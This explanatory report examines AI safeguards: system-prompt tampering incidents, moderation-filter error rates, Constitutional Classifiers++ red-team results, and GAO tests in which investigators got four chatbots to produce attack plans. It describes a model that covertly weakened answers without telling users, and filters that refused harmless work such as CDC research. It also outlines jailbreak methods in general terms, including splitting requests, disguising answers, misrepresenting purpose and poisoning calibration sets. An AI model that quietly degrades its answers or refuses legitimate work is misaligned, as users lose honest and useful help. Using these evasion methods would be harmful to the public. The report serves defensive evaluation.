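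Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that enforcing the limit this way avoided helping the developers most willing to break its terms. Researchers objected that a tool should either do what they ask or tell them it won't. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologised within about a day of the release and said it would make the restriction visible.

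Whether this was manipulation is debatable. Anthropic had disclosed the restriction, but in one paragraph of a 319-page document, where a user who received a weakened answer had no reason to look. Without that disclosure, outsiders would have struggled to find the restriction. Someone who sent 1,000 random requests from ordinary traffic would have had only about a 26% chance of triggering it at least once, and the result would have looked like a mediocre answer. Grok's May edit, by contrast, was easy to notice because its effects appeared in replies about baseball.

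The same power was at issue in a legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and the company refused. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and the department later ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

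Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes both sides' arguments and the appeals court's September 25 decision. The department cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" and an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Officials said this made them doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote kill switch. In May, it had argued that it couldn't control its models once the government deployed them in classified settings, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

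The judges ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. In response to the kill-switch argument, the majority said that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber". They said "manipulate" in the law covers changes made with good intentions, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the word required subversive and deceptive acts, and that the law was never meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

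The majority's technical point is sound but incomplete. A customer who holds a copy of a model can stop the provider from altering it, but will eventually want a better model, and the provider decides how to train that one. However, the customer can test a new model before accepting it, but can't do the same when a provider edits a hosted system prompt overnight. The ruling was about what Anthropic could do in the future, and doesn't establish that the company ever sabotaged a deployed model.

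The majority's definition of manipulation also includes conduct that most engineers would call configuration. A restriction written into a contract has a declared purpose, and a model that enforces it is working as described. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, makes the related complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

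The ruling may be overturned. In August, a federal court in California set aside a separate designation based on a narrower law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

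### Which controls would have worked

Four common controls apply to prompts much as they do to code. A company can have a second person approve each change, keep every earlier version, limit who and what may write to the prompt, and publish the text. The table gives a judgment of what each control would have done in these cases. The Lilli entries cover the rewrite that CodeWall described, which nobody is known to have attempted.

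| Case | Second person's approval | Version history | Restricted write access | Public prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Probably stopped it | Made it easy to undo | Stopped it, if the employee had no permission to edit | Exposed it after it went live |
| Grok, May 2025 | Stopped it, if nobody could skip the approval | Identified the account that made the edit | Perhaps, depending on who made the edit | Confirmed the cause sooner, if publication was automatic |
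| Grok, July 2025 | Only if the reviewer saw the complete prompt | Only if it recorded the complete prompt | No effect | No effect, since the public copy lacked the line |
| Lilli, possible rewrite | No effect on a direct change to the database | Helped, if stored somewhere else | Stopped it | No effect outside the firm |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Stopped it, if required for every release | Helped with removal | Stopped it | Did not stop it, as the code was already public |
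| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | No effect, since the company approved the policy | No effect unless outsiders could see it | No effect | Could reveal changes to the prompt, but not to the model |

Restricting write access works best against intruders. Lilli's web software needed permission to read the system prompts, but not to change them. If McKinsey had given it read-only access to them, the same break-in might still have exposed the prompts but could not have altered them. In its notice, AWS blames a key with excessive permissions.

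Against employees, requiring a second person's approval is more useful, because someone must always have permission to edit the prompt. A rule requiring approval isn't enough, since xAI had one in May and one person got round it. The control works only if the deployment system blocks any prompt without a recorded approval and no single employee can turn that block off.

Many products assemble their prompts from several pieces of text and code just before sending them to the model. A reviewer might have approved xAI's July code update without seeing anything offensive in it, because the harmful lines were already stored elsewhere. Showing reviewers the complete prompt before and after each update would have revealed the returning lines. Automatically comparing the prompt with an approved copy, or running test questions after each change, can catch the same error.

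A version history of the system prompt mainly helps operators end an incident sooner and explain what happened. It should record the complete prompt, the time of each change and the account responsible. The people and software able to change the prompt should not be able to alter its history, because an intruder who can rewrite both can erase the evidence.

Publishing system prompts is the safeguard least likely to prevent tampering, since readers see a change only after the company publishes it. It helped people detect the February change because many of them were reading a prompt that matched the one in use. In May, the chatbot's responses were so odd that users noticed the problem without seeing the prompt. Publication is most useful for detecting subtle edits, but only if the system publishes the prompt automatically when it goes live. It also lets attackers read the instructions, so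 it suits a consumer chatbot better than an internal tool with confidential business rules.

The pharmacy chain could adopt most of these controls cheaply by keeping its prompt with the rest of its code, where approval and version history are standard features. The main drawback is delay. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night, a two-person approval rule would have required a second approver to be available. A company can reduce that problem by letting one person restore any previously approved version, while requiring approval for new wording.

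None of this constrains a provider acting on its own policy. Customers can ask for advance notice of changes, time to test a replacement model, and a fixed version of the current model, though the fixed version protects them only until the provider retires it.

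## Moderation filters and their measured error rates

Moderation filters are separate from the model and its system prompt, so they keep working if somebody rewrites the prompt or gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A filter can wrongly let harmful text through or block harmless text, and the easiest way to reduce one kind of error is to accept more of the other.

### From a score to a decision

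A filter is a classifier that gives text a score, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text it rates as more likely to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks or flags anything that scores at or above it.

Suppose the pharmacy chain tests its self-harm filter on 1,000 harmless questions and 100 harmful ones. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter flags 50 of the harmless questions and catches 90 of the harmful ones. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless text it flags, is 5%, and it misses 10% of the harmful questions. If the chain raises the threshold to 0.9, the scores stay the same, but the filter flags only five harmless questions and catches only 60 harmful ones. The chain has to decide whether catching another 30 harmful questions is worth turning away 45 more harmless ones, such as those from worried parents.

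A fair comparison between two filters therefore holds the false alarm rate fixed. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared a small classifier with a much larger filter that writes out its reasoning first. The two had similar F1 scores, 82.9 and 82.1 out of 100. F1 is high only if a filter catches most harmful text and most of what it flags is harmful. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, the small classifier caught 44.8% of the harmful text and the reasoning filter caught 10.1%. The reasoning filter's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a strict threshold can't separate the clearest cases from the rest. Na built the small classifier, but regardless of which filter did better, two filters with similar F1 scores can perform very differently at the strict settings that commercial products need.

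Filter scores that look like probabilities can be unreliable. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the average gap between filters' confidence and how often they were right. For ShieldGemma 27B, a filter from Google, the gap was 4 percentage points on one set of test questions and 36 on another. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance of harm, and operators can find a suitable threshold only by testing the filter on text like their customers'.

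Providers also adjust this trade-off after release. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. If a classifier flags a biology question to Fable 5, the question goes to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these handovers by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. That figure alone doesn't show whether the update also let more harmful questions through. Anthropic again chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, which has stronger hacking abilities. Anthropic says this model's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

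### Model updates that shift the scores

A well-chosen threshold can become unsuitable even if the filter stays the same. Some filters are probes, which score the model's internal activity. When a provider updates the model, that activity changes, and so do the probe's scores. Google has added probes to its Gemini products, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how 16 updates to public models changed the false alarm rates of guardrail probes. Before each update they set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and afterwards they left both the probe and the threshold unchanged. The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In nine later comparisons, which used different kinds of update and a different prompt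 format, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

AUROC, a common quality check, would not have revealed any of this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it never changed by more than 0.0058. If an update adds the same amount to every score, AUROC stays the same because the order of the prompts does, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

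The operator can restore the false alarm rate by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold until the filter flags 1% of them again. This worked in all nine of the initial comparisons. However, an attacker can tamper with the stored set. When Shire and Kim corrupted 1% of a stored set of 1,000 prompts, the reset filter caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. So few corrupted prompts are enough because a 1% threshold depends on only the ten or so highest scores in the set. The stored prompts therefore need the same restricted access and version history as a system prompt.

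### Reading the question, the answer or both

An output filter can check the model's answer directly, while an input filter has to predict it from the prompt. But an output filter that isn't also given the prompt can miss harm that depends on what the user asked.

Filters with publicly available weights tend to do worse on responses than on requests. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter filter from Meta, caught 63.4% of harmful requests and 53.6% of harmful responses. WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, caught 90.5% and 72.3%. Overall accuracy can hide how much harm a filter misses. Llama Guard 3 still classified 86.5% of all requests correctly, because most requests in the test were harmless and it passed most of those.

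An exchange filter reads the answer together with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic. It first checks the question alone, then checks the growing answer in batches of tokens, each time in the context of the whole conversation. This used about 50% more computing power than the company's earlier pair of separate filters, partly because a larger classifier now had to read every answer.

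### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic introduced its first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trained these filters on examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they used 23.7% more computing power and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries.

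Further testing found two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the input and output filters. An attacker could break a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the question. Both also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of advanced science questions, two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the difference between those two results is a concern, because attackers may find versions that reduce accuracy less.

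The new system reads whole exchanges in two stages. A probe screens all traffic, and at each token it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(z), where z = W·ψ + b and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here ψ is a long list of numbers describing the activity in all the model's layers at that token. Training sets the weights W and the constant b, and σ converts the raw score z into a probability. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed ψ. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters.

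The probe gives a new score at every token, and one flag is enough to stop the answer, so an answer of 1,000 tokens creates 1,000 chances of a false alarm. To reduce that risk, training averages the raw score over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 10, the unsmoothed probe would indicate near-certain harm at that one token, but the average is about −3.1, which is firmly harmless. A harmful passage should produce high scores for many tokens in a row, which would raise the average. In use, the system replaces this window with a running average that favours recent tokens, because it then needs to store only one number.

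The probe's training labels apply to a whole exchange, but a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. Ordinary training would train the probe to associate those sentences with harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight to tokens where the probe is already most confident of harm. This weighting lets the probe score a harmless opening as harmless and heavily penalizes confident false alarms.

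If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In tests, the mistakes of the probe and the separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, so each could correct some of the other's errors. An oversensitive probe is also acceptable, because sending an exchange to the second stage doesn't interrupt the user.

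Anthropic tested the system on a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The test was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores traffic without affecting the answers. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate for harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. In the paper, though, 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged. Some of those may have been harmful, so the false alarm rate could be lower. The drop is only about a third when measured against Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the older system, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate versions refused even less.

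| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% range | Real traffic refused | Added computing cost, older system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange filters in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
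| Probe, then second classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is in computing power. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4.

### How much one vulnerability can show

The attempts in the table came from people Anthropic paid to attack the filters, with maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000. They tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and each answer scored at least half as high for detail as one from an unguarded model.

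The new system's rate of 0.005 per thousand is about a quarter of the older system's 0.019, but it depends on a single event. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% range then runs between two values of λ, the expected number of vulnerabilities. At the lower end, there is only a 2.5% chance of finding one or more:

1 − exp(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025

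At the upper end, there is only a 2.5% chance of finding one or none:

exp(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57

Dividing by 198 gives a range of about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. For the older system, 13 vulnerabilities give a range of 0.010 to 0.032, most of which lies within the first range.

Overlapping ranges don't prove that two rates are equal. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious vulnerabilities. If both systems were equally easy to break and the 14 vulnerabilities had fallen at random among all 893,000 attempts, the new system would have had one or none about 15% of the time. The result favours the new system, but chance could explain it.

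Even these calculations understate the uncertainty, because the attempts weren't independent. One attacker may spend thousands of attempts refining a promising idea, while another may never come close to succeeding. The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the two later systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with the scoring guides, and paid more for attacks that worked on every question. These changes probably made the later campaigns a harder test of the filters, in which case the raw comparison understates the improvement. The older filters also protected a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, though Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

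Another problem, which more attempts wouldn't fix, is that paid volunteers may not include the most capable attackers. In the bounty programme for the version with two exchange filters, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that drew answers to all eight questions at nearly the detail of an unguarded model. But according to a footnote, experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody had found one for the final system when the paper came out, after about 1,700 hours of attacks, but the experts' success against the two-filter version is a reason not to conclude that none exists.

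A filter can also fail when its classifier is accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as effective jailbreaks. A configuration error can cause the system to send the classifier the wrong text or ignore its output.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed in June 2026 to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic disputed that it was a real jailbreak. On July 1, after US export controls prompted by a jailbreak technique, Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. This figure is useful for a known technique, but it doesn't measure how the classifier handles untried ones.

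### Open filters on public and new prompts

Most companies can't use Anthropic's filters, and many rely on open ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open filters on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, at 85.3%. It correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts Young wrote, many of which presented harmful requests as ordinary business or research.

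The drop is too large to be due to sampling error. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the filter's accuracy on prompts of this type was probably no higher than 42%. A more serious concern is that the new set also has a much larger share of harmful prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless conversations, which most filters easily classify correctly, while all but ten of the new prompts were harmful.

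Young's totals can be used to separate the effect of new attacks from the effect of a different mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so its drop is real. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so nearly all of its apparent drop comes from the mix of prompts. Young's conclusion that every filter got substantially worse on new attacks is therefore too broad.

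Young suggests that Qwen3Guard-8B may have seen the public prompts during training (contamination), but acknowledges that the test can't prove it. The new prompts may simply be harder. Young also wrote them in styles expected to succeed, so they are a poor sample of what real attackers send. To isolate contamination, a test would need new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty, to check whether the filter still did worse on them.

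IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B had the smallest drop in accuracy, from 56.2% to 49.7%. It was right only about half the time on both sets, so it had little accuracy to lose, though Young presents the small drop as the best generalisation. Granite Guardian and an NVIDIA filter are both language models trained to act as filters, but they sometimes responded to the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. Granite Guardian did this in 11.1% of cases and the NVIDIA filter in 13.6%.

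Other researchers cannot repeat the test exactly because Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse. Related tests from 2026 support parts of the result. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one detector had a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, but an F1 of zero on 200 unseen prompts. The detector's purpose may explain some of this gap, since a filter for spotting manipulative instructions needn't flag a plainly worded harmful request. The unseen prompts came from JailbreakBench, which Young counts among the familiar public collections, so they may not be new to other filters.

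*TRACE* (2026) compares 18 filters and finds a better balance between missed harm and false alarms than Young did. On prompts, PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of harmful items and flagged 9.11% of harmless ones. On attacks that disguise the request's text, its F1 fell to about 30% for the model's final answers and 15% for the model's written reasoning. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which was written by the developers of a rival filter, also tested altered requests. Altering the requests lowered Llama Guard 4's miss rate from 38% to 16% but raised its false alarm rate from 7% to 24%. The filter may have been reacting more to unusual text than to harmful meaning.

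A filter's error rate also depends on the type of harm. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 did much better on a curated set of rule violations than on instructions injected into an agent's tasks. It is trained to detect harmful content, but a hidden instruction to send somebody a file may contain nothing offensive. The table lists results for this filter.

| What Llama Guard 3 (8B) had to judge | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged | Source |
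|---|---|---|---|
| Curated rule violations | 85% | 9% | *What Can Be Enforced?* |
| Requests from several benchmarks | 63% | not given | *RealGuard* |
| Altered requests | 62% | 8% | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* |
| Unaltered requests | 57% | 2% | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* |
| Injected instructions | 54% | 10% | *What Can Be Enforced?* |
| Responses | 34% | 1% | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* |
| Mostly jailbreak prompts | 22% | 3% | Young |

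The filter caught between 22% and 85% of harmful messages, mostly because the tests differed. For example, some collected jailbreak prompts are only templates, and a content filter might reasonably pass a template that contains no harmful question. The pharmacy chain would learn more by testing the filter on a few hundred of its own customers' messages, labelled by its staff, than from any row of the table.

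### Errors by automated judges

Tests of attacks produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers usually determine whether an attack succeeded by having another language model judge whether each answer is harmful. That model is also a classifier, and its errors affect the published results.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the arithmetic for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The same reasoning applies to attacks. Let θ be the true share of attacks that succeed, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average:

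measured rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Suppose a judge correctly identifies 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 10% of failed ones as successes. If 1% of attacks truly succeed, the measured success rate will be 10.8%, and almost all of the counted successes will be harmless answers. If 80% succeed, the measured rate will be 74%. Judge errors therefore tend to make strong defences look worse than they are and weak ones look better, which understates the difference between them.

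Researchers can correct the figure if they know the judge's error rates:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (10.8% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) gives back the true 1%. To estimate s and f, people have to label a sample of answers. In one case from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers are enough to narrow the uncertainty to a range ten percentage points wide. That is precise enough for a filter that fails a third of the time, but far too coarse for one that fails one time in a thousand. The correction also breaks down as s approaches f, because the judge is then close to guessing and its verdicts reveal little about the true rate.

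*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges' verdicts against human labels. One judge had marked 6,642 answers that four open models gave under attack as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Using several judges together didn't solve the problem, since they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

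This test was unusually hard because every answer in it had already triggered one judge, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The same judges would be right much more often over all the answers in an ordinary evaluation. The result still applies to attacks that make many attempts and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison, an attack that relied on heavy repetition had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it.

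Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers++ also used automated grading. One wrong grade would seldom cause a false report of a serious vulnerability, since an attack had to be graded successful on at least six questions to count. But overly strict grading could hide a real vulnerability, and since the tests found only one, a second would double the rate.

### False alarms as an attack

An attacker may also want a filter to block other people's harmless text, which NIST would class as an availability breakdown. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) described this threat for text filters. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), Shi, Zhou and colleagues used changes that people would not notice to make four open image-and-text filters reject harmless pictures in up to 84% of tests.

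The victim, an ordinary customer who has done nothing wrong, receives a refusal that looks like any other false alarm. If the provider counts flags against accounts, the flag could also go on the customer's record. Operators may respond by loosening the filter or turning it off, which would make it easier to get harmful requests through. The experiment assumed that the attacker had the filter's weights, which anyone can get for an open filter, so it doesn't show that the attack would work on a private one.

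*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) notes that extending a filter to cover images closes a gap but also makes it refuse more harmless traffic. An attacker who can't get a forbidden answer may then trigger the filter to block permitted ones instead.

An attacker can get a similar result by making the filter too slow to answer. The operator must then choose between letting unchecked text through, as Microsoft's service does when its filter is unavailable, and blocking it. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports a test of an agent whose filter blocked any action it couldn't check in time. The filter refused 34 of the agent's 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks out of ten, down from five. Ten tasks are too few to measure the loss precisely, but refusing most of the agent's actions clearly disrupted its work.

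To an operator, a deliberate flood of false alarms can look much like the accidental one Shire and Kim measured, when an update raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%. Rerunning a stored set of harmless prompts helps tell them apart. If the filter flags more of those prompts than before, the filter or the model has changed. If it flags them at the usual rate, the incoming traffic has changed, and the operator can look for a common source, such as one picture that many customers have uploaded.

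## What happens when several layers are tested together

A filter that misses 5% of harmful requests can still be useful if other layers catch nearly everything it lets through. Whether they do depends on how often the layers miss the same requests, and nobody can measure that by testing one layer at a time.

### The arithmetic of layered defence

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot has an input filter, a safety-trained model and an output filter, and each misses 5% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one layer makes a miss by another no more likely, the chance that all three miss the same request is:

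0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

Now suppose that 1% of harmful requests have some feature that defeats every layer. Each layer still misses 5% overall, so separate tests give the same results as before. That leaves each layer missing about 4% of the remaining requests, and the share that passes all three is:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404³ ≈ 0.01007, or about 1 in 99

Out of 80,000 harmful requests, 10 would get through in the first case and about 805 in the second, or about 80 times as many.

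The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of shared weakness and adds a fourth layer that also misses 5% and has the same weakness.

| Harmful requests that defeat every layer | Share passing three layers | Share passing four layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 895 | 1 in 994 |
| 1% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 100 |
| 5%, so that all misses coincide | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

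With a shared weakness of 1%, the fourth layer makes almost no difference. Halving the weakness to 0.5% would help far more, reducing the share that passes three layers to 1 in 196.

An operator can check whether the layers miss the same requests by testing each layer on the requests that the others missed. If misses are independent, every layer should miss 5% of those too. With the 1% weakness, the second layer misses 23% of what got past the first, and the third misses 87% of what got past both. The test needs a lot of data, though. The pharmacy chain would have to start with about 8,600 harmful requests to collect 100 that pass the first two layers.

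Extra layers also raise more false alarms. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 1% of harmless questions, the chatbot blocks almost 3% of them when the errors are independent, but only 1% when all three layers block the same questions. Layers that make different mistakes therefore tend to stop more attacks but also more legitimate work. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

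### Why misses coincide

Layers often learn from the same examples. A developer may train a model and its filter on the same public collections of harmful requests, or generate examples for both from one set of written guidelines. Neither layer is then trained on topics missing from those sources.

The layers may also be similar models. Many filters are small language models, sometimes from the same family as the model they guard, and trained on much of the same text. If either the filter or the model handles a dialect or a disguised request badly, the other probably will too. Constitutional Classifiers++ reduces this overlap by pairing a probe with a separate classifier.

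Some blind spots come from missing information, so better training can't remove them. The input filter, the model and the output filter all assess the same conversation, with no way to verify who is asking or why. A false explanation that gets past one layer may well get past the others, though account records can supply different evidence.

A faulty setting can also make layers fail together, for example by disconnecting the input and output filters, however different their classifiers are.

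The figure of 1 in 8,000 is also an average over a fixed set of harmful requests, but attackers don't choose requests at random. After a refusal, an attacker can try something else, and can reuse or share whatever eventually works. A weakness that affects 1% of the requests in a test set could account for most attempts a month after attackers discover it.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the GAO tested complete products, with whatever safety training, filters and account checks their providers had in place. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on November 18, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms as of April. After consulting experts, the agency chose two scenarios: an attack meant to kill many people and an attack on infrastructure meant to cause economic harm. Investigators randomly assigned each product to a scenario and labeled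 the products with letters, so readers can't tell which product gave which result.

Each of the four products took less than 12 hours to give investigators information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Safeguards triggered in every case, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with techniques that GAO describes as common.

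GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but the plans still contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that site visits showed one plan had roads in the wrong place. GAO's judgment that an attacker could have used the plans therefore doesn't mean that every detail was right.

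The arithmetic above assumes that a request is finished once any layer catches it. In a chatbot, a refusal usually ends only one answer, and the user can type another question. The result therefore does not contradict the arithmetic, even though at least one layer in each product detected a problem.

Later safeguards can also act too late. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that one product locked GAO's account only after supplying the information. Another erased parts of a conversation, which looked like a safeguard, but GAO thought this might have been an error.

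GAO withheld its methods to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell why the layers failed. The successful prompts may have exploited a weakness common to every layer, or the investigators may have kept trying until each layer missed something. A layer that works from different evidence would address a shared weakness, but stopping repeated attempts requires a layer that records earlier refusals.

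### What four successes can establish

Investigators ran the experiment once on each product, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four trials succeeded, so such failures aren't very rare for a determined tester, but four trials are too few to give a precise success rate. If every trial had the same chance of success, the 95% range for that chance would run from about 40% to 100%.

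Each trial also consisted of hours of work by people trying to get past the safeguards. Even if every trial succeeded, the success rate per prompt could be tiny, and the result would not show how often a casual user would receive the same material. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The design doesn't allow a ranking of the companies either. Each product faced one scenario, so a difference between two products could come from their safeguards, the scenario or luck. Random assignment kept GAO from choosing which product got the harder task, but separating these causes would take many more trials.

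The most contested question is how much the chatbots added. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" and says the chatbots assembled it into viable plans within hours, rather than weeks or months. That is plausible, since people use chatbots to collect and organise scattered material, but GAO did not measure how long the same work would take without AI. According to Raw Story, the companies objected that the test had no control group to show whether a search engine would have produced the same material.

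A fair comparison would give similar groups of people the same task, let only some of the groups use a chatbot, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Without such a comparison, GAO's tests are good evidence that safeguards failed but much weaker evidence of how much the failures would help an attacker.

### The companies' replies

GAO printed comments from all four companies with its findings. Mascaro reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content "by misrepresenting the purpose of a request", and took the finding seriously, but said it could not verify GAO's results. The concession is more informative than the caveat because a false purpose exploits the missing information described earlier. Adding another classifier that reads the same conversation may do little to fix that problem.

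Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models and that the company continues to improve them. The results therefore may not describe Google's products in November, several months after the tests, but the reply isn't evidence that the newer models would pass. OpenAI welcomed the opportunity to respond to the findings and referred to "the work that remains".

SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. It also pointed out that GAO had used a paid US account. According to Raw Story, the company considers such accounts to have a "lower risk profile" and moderates them under different rules. The tests may therefore overstate what an anonymous free user could obtain, but an attacker can also buy a subscription. If a provider relaxes several layers for accounts it trusts, misjudging one account weakens all of those layers together, so they may all fail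 to stop the same attack.

ABC News reports that all four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO's single round of tests can't show whether those changes worked.

The findings may still affect the law. Maggie Hassan, the senator who requested the study, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans hearings on AI risks. According to Raw Story, Hassan wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards. Such a law would have to define "adequate". The test can't provide that definition, because all four leading products failed it and it doesn't distinguish a product that failed after eleven hours from one that failed after ten minutes.

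### Measuring the time to failure

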